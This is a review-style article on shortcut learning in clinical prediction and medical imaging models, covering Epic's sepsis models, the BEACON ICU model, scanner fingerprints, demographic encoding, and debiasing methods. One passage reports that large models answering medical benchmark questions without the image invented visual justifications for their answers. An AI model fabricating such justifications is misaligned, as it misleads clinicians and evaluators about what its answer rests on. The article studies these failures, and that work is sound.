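Yang and colleagues argue that removing every order, prescription and timestamp, and training only on measurements of the patient, would still leave traces of clinicians' suspicions in the data, because suspicion prompts measurements as well. A worried nurse takes a patient's blood pressure more often, so both the readings and their number still reflect her concern.

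Clinicians' decisions are harder to remove from the label than from the features. Gao and colleagues predicted laboratory-confirmed bloodstream infections, so a patient could count as infected only if someone had tested their blood. Suppose two wards each have 1,000 patients with catheters, and 100 patients on each ward have an infection. Staff on one ward test 90 of the infected patients, and staff on the other test 50. The recorded infection rates are 9% and 5%. Even without order features, a model can learn to give lower risks to patients like those on the second ward, and so partly predict whom staff will test. This would improve its score on an internal test, because the test labels miss the same infections.

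Care can also change the outcome itself, as in the proposed explanation that intensive care reduced deaths among patients with asthma. The deaths were presumably recorded correctly, and asthma is a medical condition rather than an order placed by staff, so removing traces of staff actions from the inputs would have left the asthma pattern in place.

Testing whether a model recognises a change in a patient's condition requires a label that does not come from later care. Yang and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to judge patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only the observations, drainage and laboratory results available by 6 am. The reviewers would not know who later had a complication, and the cases would include patients who recovered without one. This would be slow and expensive, and Yang and colleagues did not try it.

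### When such a model is still useful

A model that repeats clinicians' suspicions can still be accurate, and for some purposes accuracy is enough. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan staffing and beds. In another set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the risk, correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and only a doctor choosing that care needs the repaired version.

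In the lactate example, the program gives the 170 patients with an order a risk of 47% and the other 830 a risk of 2.4%. These risks add up to 100 deteriorations, the number that actually occurred, so a manager could use them to plan the number of intensive-care beds. They don't help a doctor decide which of the 170 to see first, because all 170 have the same score.

Using a model to rank patients already under investigation is reasonable only if it can distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones within that group. Developers can check this by calculating the AUROC among patients whose clinicians have ordered the test. Because all these patients have the order, its presence can't help the model rank them, so a high AUROC must come from other information, such as the test results or other signs of staff concern. A high AUROC in this group would not show that the model works before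 anyone has ordered a test.

Both uses also require that clinicians keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Agniel and colleagues caution that a model built on the habits of two hospitals might be useful only there, and would need updating as those habits change. If the hospital in the example began ordering lactate for every patient on admission, the same program would predict 471 deteriorations among the next 1,000 patients, though only 100 would occur.

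## Observation of sepsis and intensive-care models in use

The lactate program is hypothetical, but a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals has raised the same worry. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. The alert is meant to get antibiotics and fluids to patients sooner, which can save lives.

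### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and reported a similar AUROC of 0.65.

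Epic and the Michigan team counted different patients as septic, so this gap alone is not evidence of a shortcut. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise.

The better reason to suspect a shortcut was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order only once they suspect an infection.

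Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well version 1 predicted sepsis before doctors began to act. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and gave each stay the highest score the model produced before a chosen cut-off time. They used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a proxy for when doctors recognized sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

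| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 is a poor measure of early warning because it includes scores from after the patient met the criteria. Before the first relevant order, the model ranked patients no better than chance and missed four out of five cases.

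The AUROC depended on the proxy. It was 0.61 when the researchers dropped only the predictions made after an order for fluids, and 0.53 when they dropped those made after an order for blood cultures. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the lower figure fits the idea that the model relied on their suspicion. But diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier than treatment, so the remaining predictions are made earlier, when sepsis is harder to predict.

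### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs as version 1 did, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The study defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, researchers infer that an infection was suspected from a culture order and antibiotics.

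The researchers first scored the predictions made before a patient met these criteria. They then scored only those that also came before the first order for an antibiotic, lactate test or culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the earliest order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
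| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time to the sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time to the earliest order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have sepsis, at a threshold that flags 60% of septic patients before they meet the sepsis criteria. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

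Version 2's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when measured before the earliest doctor's order. If the model only repeated doctors' orders, its AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5, as the lactate program's did. This is good evidence that not every sepsis model merely follows the doctors, even though version 1 seemed to and a network could predict deaths from first-day charges alone. Easier patients can't explain the improvement, because version 1 ran in the background on the same visits and did worse at every site.

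Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model still uses some care-process features. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list medication administration and procedures among its inputs. A model can use traces of care and still predict accurately before the most informative ones appear.

In Oregon, the AUROC fell by only 0.03, but the median lead time fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4. Much of the apparent lead time therefore came after staff had begun to act. For about a quarter of the cases the model caught there, the alert gave essentially no warning before the order.

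The AUROCs also exclude some patients who became septic very early. Epic advises hospitals not to use the model's scores in the first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for 9.8% of septic visits at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

The AUROC also rises when many pairs of patients are easy to rank. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 visits at the Massachusetts hospital system Mass General Brigham, and 68.1% of these were emergency visits by people who then went home. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the overall figure therefore probably comes from ranking patients who were ill enough to be admitted above those who were not.

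Staff at the four health systems could see the alerts, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which then helped to create the sepsis label that made the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, which makes a large effect on the labels unlikely. At Mass General Brigham the model ran silently, so its alerts could not have influenced the labels. But the Sepsis-3 label still counts only patients whom doctors eventually tested and treated, so neither study could measure how well the model finds sepsis that doctors miss entirely.

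### What a cut-off changes

The sepsis studies show why the fall in AUROC after a cut-off (0.15 for version 1 and at most 0.03 for version 2) does not measure the doctors' contribution, as Yang and colleagues warn.

Kamran and colleagues built a second model without any orders among its inputs. It used vital signs, nursing scores, patient characteristics and past visits. Its AUROC still fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first sign of treatment planning. A patient is often less visibly ill at that earlier point, and the record is shorter. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders on record by then, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Some of version 1's larger fall would therefore probably have happened even if it had ignored orders altogether. (The nursing scores may carry some clinical concern too, so the second model isn't a perfect control.)

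Giving each stay its highest score can also distort the AUROC, because patients with more predictions have more chances of a high one. For example, a program might issue a random number every 15 minutes, giving a septic patient 10 numbers before the first order and a patient without sepsis 30 before going home. The highest of the 40 numbers belongs to the septic patient with probability 10/40, so the program's AUROC for such pairs is 0.25. If the septic patient had 30 numbers and the other had 10, the AUROC would be 0.75.

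In Kamran and colleagues' data, septic patients met the sepsis criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. This difference may have lowered the AUROC, and an earlier cut-off could lower it further by removing more of the septic patients' scores. The AUROC of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the model tended to score septic patients lower than the others, but it is not evidence that version 1 warned doctors early.

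Short stays can make a model look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

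That low figure may not apply to hospitals that tune the model, since Tufts used the untuned version. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours at four health systems. But they did not average the AUROC hour by hour, so their figures could be higher partly because sepsis is more common early in a stay.

A cut-off can also change the mix of patients. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing information alone would not raise the second measure. The remaining patients were probably mainly those whose doctors later ordered lactate. Sepsis is more common in that group, and patients with and without it are harder to tell apart.

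Dutta and colleagues found no fall in performance when they cut off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order. This is unsurprising, because they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the earlier of those two events, so the cut-off removed little.

Even a model that detects sepsis before the formal criteria are met may not do so early enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The median lead times at Emory and MetroHealth were shorter. Doctors on a busy ward may well be slower than doctors reading a prepared case, but a model trained on the formal onset predicts a time when treatment should already have begun.

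### A falling risk score in Bern

A model that reacts to orders can also fail by not raising an alert when nobody orders anything. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. The paper proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording a model's inputs and outputs each time it runs, along with what happened afterwards. The 2026 version of the preprint applies MedLog to BEACON, a model that estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail.

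The log held 223,840 records from 212 patients. The researchers selected the 8,718 records, from 72 patients, that preceded circulatory failure by no more than eight hours. An ideal model would predict a high risk for all of them. The mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Noori and colleagues conclude that BEACON partly uses the recency of laboratory tests as a proxy for clinical concern.

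Staff had complained that BEACON sounded too often just after admission. The team found in the log that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and suppressed those. But staff at the bedside could not notice when an alarm failed to sound. A doctor who sees the risk gradually fall overnight may conclude that the patient is recovering and postpone the next blood test, even though the only change is that the last test is now older.

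BEACON's developers tested for this problem before anyone used the model. They resampled the test data to imitate a hospital that measures every patient at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled times with missing blood pressure or lactate values "ambiguous" and excluded them from both training and testing. The last result is likely to be old at those times, so the offline test left out most of the situations in which the problem appears.

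The exclusion also allows another explanation. If the training data contained few patients with day-old lactate results, BEACON's low scores for such patients may come from poor extrapolation rather than a learned link between testing and clinicians' concern. The averages also compare different patients. Those who had gone a day without a test probably looked healthier in other ways, which may explain some of the fall in predicted risk. The low scores are just as unsafe under either explanation, because all of these records came shortly before circulatory failure.

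BEACON may affect the testing it depends on. Staff tested lactate within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. Adjusted for the time since the previous test, the testing rate was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

If alarms do prompt tests, they could create a feedback loop. A patient who sets off an alarm gets a new lactate result, which keeps the risk estimate up to date, while a patient whose score has faded gets no alarm and perhaps no test, so the score stays low. A later model trained on these records would learn an even stronger association between recent tests and high risk. But Noori and colleagues point out that the doctor may have independently noticed the same deterioration that raised the model's score, and would have ordered the test anyway.

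MedLog exposed a different failure in a model of tetanus severity at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. The model kept issuing frequent alerts while patients were recovering. Most of its training patients came from studies that stopped recording around the fifth day, before recovery, so the training data may have included too few examples of recovering patients. This explanation is tentative because the pilot had only 15 patients.

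### Missed appointments at Mount Sinai

Noori and colleagues also examined an Epic model that predicts whether patients at Mount Sinai in New York will miss an appointment. It covered 791,319 patients and had an AUROC of 0.646. One of the features it overweighted was an administrative one, whether the appointment had been modified after booking, as happens with rescheduling. The predicted no-show rate was 10.2 percentage points higher for modified appointments than for unmodified ones, but the observed rate was only 3.8 points higher.

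Modified appointments carry some extra risk, so the feature is a valid predictor, but the model gives it too much weight. Epic developed the model on appointments from two health systems between 2014 and 2017, and the association may have been stronger there. Mount Sinai's schedulers could also see the scores and call high-risk patients. When a patient attends because of a reminder, an accurate prediction looks wrong, so these calls may explain part of the error.

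The stakes are lower than in intensive care, but a patient who moved an appointment and arrives on time could still find someone else booked into the same slot, because schedulers may double-book when the predicted risk of a no-show is high.

### Cause and harm

These studies observed models without controlling the patients, tests or treatments involved. They can show that BEACON's score was lower when the lactate result was older, but not how much of the difference the result's age caused. Measuring that would require changing only the result's age in a stored record and running the model again.

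Finding out whether an alarm causes a test, or helps the patient, requires withholding alarms at random. The Bern team is doing this in the trial that the MedLog records come from. The trial randomises two parts of the intensive care unit to periods with and without BEACON's alerts, and compares deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure.

Researchers have documented late or misleading scores far more than harm to patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as mortality. Kamran and colleagues warn that version 1 could encourage unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from the septic patients it misses, but they measured its predictions, not those consequences. They cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

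Epic disputes the implication that the model is of no use. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, a spokesperson said that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with it. The model could improve outcomes even if version 1 relied on doctors' orders. A lactate order shows that someone is already worried, but the patient may still wait hours for antibiotics on a busy ward, and an alert during that wait could speed up treatment. The alert would then work as a reminder rather than an early warning.

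The demand on staff attention is easier to measure. With version 2, staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Accuracy figures don't measure whether this leads staff to ignore a true alert.

BEACON comes closest to a documented danger, because patients it was monitoring went into circulatory failure after receiving very low scores. Noori and colleagues warn that such scores may reassure clinicians, but they do not attribute any delayed test or death to one.

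## Experiments that vary or remove a suspected feature

An experiment can control how strongly a feature is associated with the label, which the observational studies of BEACON and the sepsis models could not. Researchers pick a feature whose value they know for every patient, such as which scanner was used, and select training patients so that the feature agrees with the label to a chosen degree. They then test the model on groups of patients in which the association is the same as in training, absent or reversed. If the model's test score rises and falls with the association in the test data, the model uses the feature.

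Zech and colleagues did part of this when they set the pneumonia prevalence at two hospitals. Reversing the association in the test data makes the experiment more sensitive than removing it, because the shortcut then points to the wrong answer. If the association is only removed, a model that combines the shortcut with real signs of disease can still do fairly well by using the real signs.

### Two scanners of the same model

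*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The task was to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from images of the calf. The 295 participants were patients and healthy volunteers at one German hospital, which used two scanners of the same make and model.

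The two scanners left different marks on the images. One had several broken sensors and produced ring-shaped noise, while in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers reduced these marks with several corrections, but a network trained to identify the scanner still had an AUROC of 1.0 on the corrected images, and 0.98 when it received only a 3-millimetre square of tissue.

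To control the link between scanner and disease, they used the phi coefficient (φ), which measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables go together:

φ = (N₁,sick × N₂,healthy − N₂,sick × N₁,healthy) / √(N₁ × N₂ × N_sick × N_healthy)

Here N₁,sick is the number of sick people scanned on device 1, N₁ is everyone scanned on device 1, and so on. Every training set had 96 people, with 48 sick, 48 healthy and 48 from each device. For φ = −0.5, they divide like this:

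| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 12 | 36 |
| Healthy | 36 | 12 |

The formula gives φ = (12 × 12 − 36 × 36) / 48² = −0.5. With 24 people in every cell, φ would be 0. At φ = −1, all the sick people come from device 2 and all the healthy ones from device 1. Bender and colleagues trained models at nine values of φ from −1 to 1.

Models trained at φ = −0.5 had a high AUROC when the test data had the same association or a stronger one. Their AUROC fell steadily as the association in the test data weakened, vanished and then reversed. Models trained at φ = 0 performed about equally well at every test association.

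The researchers did not need a new group of patients for each test. They had one balanced test set of 64 people, measured performance separately on each device, and calculated what the overall result would be for any mixture. For sensitivity, the calculation is

sensitivity(φ) = ½(1 + φ) × sensitivity on device 1 + ½(1 − φ) × sensitivity on device 2

For specificity, the two weights are swapped. Suppose a model trained at φ = −0.5 detects 60% of sick people on device 1 and 90% on device 2, and correctly classifies 90% of healthy people on device 1 and 60% on device 2 (invented figures). Changing only the mix of patients changes the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 82.5% when the test association matches the training one, 75% when there is no association, and 67.5% when the association is reversed to +0.5.

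In the most extreme training sets, where φ was −1 or 1, the models' predictions depended entirely on the device. Such a model has a balanced accuracy of 100% if the association holds, 50% if it vanishes and 0% if it reverses. The bias was already evident at a φ of 0.25 in either direction. At that level, the data for 30 of the 48 sick people came from one device and 18 from the other, an imbalance that could arise by chance in a small study.

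The models were so easily biased partly because the disease was hard to detect (AUROC of about 0.77) and the device was easy to spot. Bender and colleagues expect a weak association to do less harm when the diagnosis is simpler or the device mark is fainter.

The study also distinguishes between the information a network encodes and the information it uses to make predictions. Even in models trained at φ = 0, the early layers contained more information about the device than about the disease. In the deeper layers, device information decreased and disease information increased, and the predictions did not differ notably between devices. When the training association was strong, device information increased towards the deeper layers instead. The areas highlighted in heat maps also shifted from the middle of the tissue towards the area above the skin, which contains only noise.

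The two devices in the experiment were different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart. The test set had only 16 people in each combination of device and health status, so one person changes a sensitivity by about 6 percentage points. The main result also held for a transformer, which has a different design from the main network.

### Features that models ignore

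In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) kept the association between feature and label at its maximum and changed which feature was tied to the label. They used breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients at Duke University. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task was to say whether a slice contained a tumour. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Other training sets tied the label to the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery.

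The researchers chose the best model using validation patients with the same artificial association. The test patients were a random sample. A patient's scan usually has slices of both kinds, so knowing the scanner helps little in the test set. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Feature tied to the label | Accuracy with the association | Accuracy on the random sample |
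|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |

When field strength perfectly predicted the label in training, the model classified every 1.5-tesla image as a tumour and every 3-tesla image as clear, although a person can't tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. Ethnicity and menopausal status also predicted the label perfectly in training, but those models still mostly worked. The fall from 0.85 to 0.72 suggests that the network used some trace of ethnicity, but it is hard to say how much this lowered accuracy, because that training set had only about a quarter as many images as the comparison set in the first row.

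Even a feature perfectly associated with the outcome therefore produces a severe shortcut only if the network can detect it easily. This fits the distinction Hermann and colleagues draw between predictivity and availability.

### Race, age and sex

Researchers have focused more on whether models can detect patient characteristics than on whether models use them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could recognise a patient's recorded race from medical images. Even the most skilled radiologists can't do this from a chest X-ray, according to *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (Trafton). *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

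It isn't always clear what such networks recognise. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, which makes sense because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably detecting known confounders, conditions that are more common in some groups than in others.

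All of this concerns encoding rather than use.

### The shortcut test

Brown and colleagues used their shortcut test to find out whether a model uses age. They changed how strongly the model encoded age and observed whether its fairness changed.

They began with a network that has two outputs, one for pleural effusion and one for age, which share internal layers. The errors of both outputs determine how the shared layers change during training, and the researchers multiplied the influence of the age error by a chosen factor. A positive factor trains the layers to keep information about age, while a factor of zero gives an ordinary effusion model. A negative factor trains the layers to make age harder to predict, a technique called gradient reversal. The researchers used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which produced 125 models.

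For each model, they measured the error in predicting age from the model's internal values, and they measured unfairness as how much the model's own error rates varied with age. To measure unfairness, they fitted one curve for the chance of detecting an effusion at each age and another for the chance of a false alarm, and averaged the steepness of the two. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measurements across the models. If age is a shortcut, models that encode less of it should be fairer, so the correlation should be negative.

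To check that the test worked, they ran it on the original data and on two altered versions. They biased one by removing some older healthy patients and younger sick ones, and balanced the other by matching the ages of the healthy and sick patients.

| Training data | Sick patients older by | AUROC of ordinary model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
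| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | about 0 years | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation was strong where the researchers created a shortcut and absent where they removed one. AUROC alone would have given the opposite impression, since the biased data produced the highest score. Balancing the ages made the model fairer without reducing accuracy. On the biased data, gradient reversal roughly halved the disparity but reduced accuracy slightly.

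Brown and colleagues report a disparity of 47% per decade for biased data. This figure comes from the slope of a logistic curve, so strictly it is a change in odds. If the model detected 80% of effusions at one age, 47% higher odds would mean detecting about 85% in patients ten years older. That is a smaller difference than the percentage suggests, but it is still large over a lifetime.

The researchers also applied the test to cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and race, in patients recorded as Black or White. Models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is positive here because they measured encoding by how well a predictor could recover race. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the ordinary one, so relying on race brought no benefit in this case.

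The test can mislead if the chosen factors don't change the encoding much, or if some age groups are too small for reliable error rates. Gradient reversal may also remove more than age. Bones and arteries change as people get older, so a network that can no longer detect age may also have lost information about them. Losing that information could then cause a change in fairness.

### Fairness at other hospitals

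Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined how corrected models behave on data from outside the hospital where they were trained. (The first author is not the Yang who wrote about clinical judgment as a shortcut.) They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings, and tested them on five other collections.

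The study measured fairness by comparing how often models made errors that would leave sick patients in different groups untreated. For a collapsed lung, the fairness gap was the difference between groups in the share of cases the model missed. Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, 0.71 for race in effusion models, and 0.59 for sex in collapsed-lung models.

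A strong correlation between encoding and unfairness in one hospital's data is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding was a poor guide to unfairness. They found this when they compared models trained on different data, where age predicted disease to different degrees. Within their biased dataset, encoding and unfairness were also correlated. The correlation is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the shortcut test provides, though, because Yang and colleagues varied general training settings, which could affect encoding and fairness separately.

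Corrections worked well at the original hospital. Some methods focused training on the group with the worst results, and others used gradient reversal to remove information about the group. In uncorrected models for detecting an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The corrected models closed this gap and had a similar AUROC.

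The corrections also tended to make calibration less equal across groups, which the AUROC does not measure. In a calibrated model, for instance, 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20% have the disease. Among models that identify normal X-rays, those with more equal error rates across age groups had less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. This is partly a mathematical constraint, because a realistic model generally can't have both equal error rates and good calibration in every group if the disease is more common in one of them.

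When the researchers tested the models on the other collections, accuracy carried over but fairness often did not. Models that detected effusion more fairly across age groups in Boston almost always did so elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (−0.50). Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

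For example, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise normal X-rays had almost the same error rate for men and women. On the Boston images, the rate at which it wrongly called sick patients healthy rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, so the model was no longer fair. Removing a shortcut through sex might not have prevented this, because the new images could be harder to read in women for some other reason.

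The model that was fairest at its original hospital was not the best choice for a new one, which matters to developers who must choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and demographic characteristic, models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer at other hospitals, and gradient reversal did best among the training methods. Encoding demographic information may therefore be a risk at a new hospital even if it does no harm at the first. In Trafton's account, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, still advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients.

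The problem persists in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text together, which can detect findings it was never given labels for. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than those for board-certified radiologists.

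### Answering without the image

Most researchers cannot retrain a large commercial model on selected patients, but they can change its input. The simplest experiment is to ask the model a question about an X-ray without including the X-ray.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on six leading models and six medical benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. At the time, models such as GPT-5 had the top scores on these benchmarks. They found that models could answer correctly with the image missing and the answer options shuffled. Models could also invent a visual justification when asked to explain an answer given without an image. Newer models were not reliably more robust than older ones, even when they scored higher.

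A model that answers correctly without the image may be using medical knowledge rather than a shortcut. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly with the images and 550 without them, when guessing would give about 250. Some of the 300 correct answers above chance may come from the wording of the options, or from questions that the model met in training. But if a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who has lost weight and coughs blood, a doctor could also guess the diagnosis before looking at the image. The experiment shows that a model can score above chance on the benchmark without reading images, but not whether it does so by using medical knowledge.

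Shuffling the options helps distinguish these explanations. Their order has no medical meaning, so a model that loses accuracy after shuffling must have relied on their position or on a memorised pattern. A model that stays accurate may still be choosing the option that sounds most like a textbook answer.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for questions without images. Language models score almost perfectly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and the researchers tested whether such scores reflect reasoning or statistical patterns in the training data. The difference matters for patients whose cases don't resemble the usual exam question. The two studies appeared in the summer and autumn of 2025, so they do not cover models released since.

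Removing an input can't show where a model learned its behavior. Bender and colleagues knew how many sick people came from each scanner, but no one outside the company knows exactly which questions a commercial model was trained on.

### Removing a known shortcut

If an experiment confirms a shortcut, the developer may want to train a model without it. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways of doing so in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One task was to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the planted shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, some of which the researchers altered with a filter that imitates equipment noise. They also used handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut.

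In the training data, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images. With equal numbers in each category, this corresponds to a correlation (φ) of 0.9.

Rebalancing changes the training data rather than the model. It repeats images from the rare combinations of sex and effusion until sex no longer predicts effusion in the training set. The model can still detect sex, but using it no longer improves predictions of effusion during training.

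Adversarial training uses gradient reversal. A second predictor tries to recover sex from the internal values, and the shared layers learn to make it fail. They minimise

L(effusion) − λ L(sex)

where L is the prediction error and λ sets how much weight the removal of sex receives.

The remaining methods split the internal values into two parts, z₁ for effusion and z₂ for sex, and add a penalty when the two parts depend on each other:

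L(effusion) + L(sex) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

They use different measures for D. Distance correlation is high if patients who are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and it is zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information measures how much z₁ reveals about z₂, and another network has to estimate it during training. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂.

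The table gives AUROCs on balanced test data, where the association is absent, and on inverted data, where it is reversed.

| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
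| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Without correction, the effusion model did slightly worse than guessing on the inverted data. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance for effusion, and more elaborate methods added little. On the eye scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation was clearly better than rebalancing alone.

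Distance correlation did poorly by itself on the X-rays, probably because the penalty conflicts with the task. When 95% of the labels agree, any z₁ that predicts effusion and any z₂ that predicts sex must be related. Rebalancing removes that conflict, but the conflict can't fully explain the poor result, since mutual information did well without rebalancing.

Maximum mean discrepancy did worst, and Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem may be that reducing this measure does not guarantee that z₁ and z₂ are independent, because two sets of values with the same distribution can be exact copies of each other.

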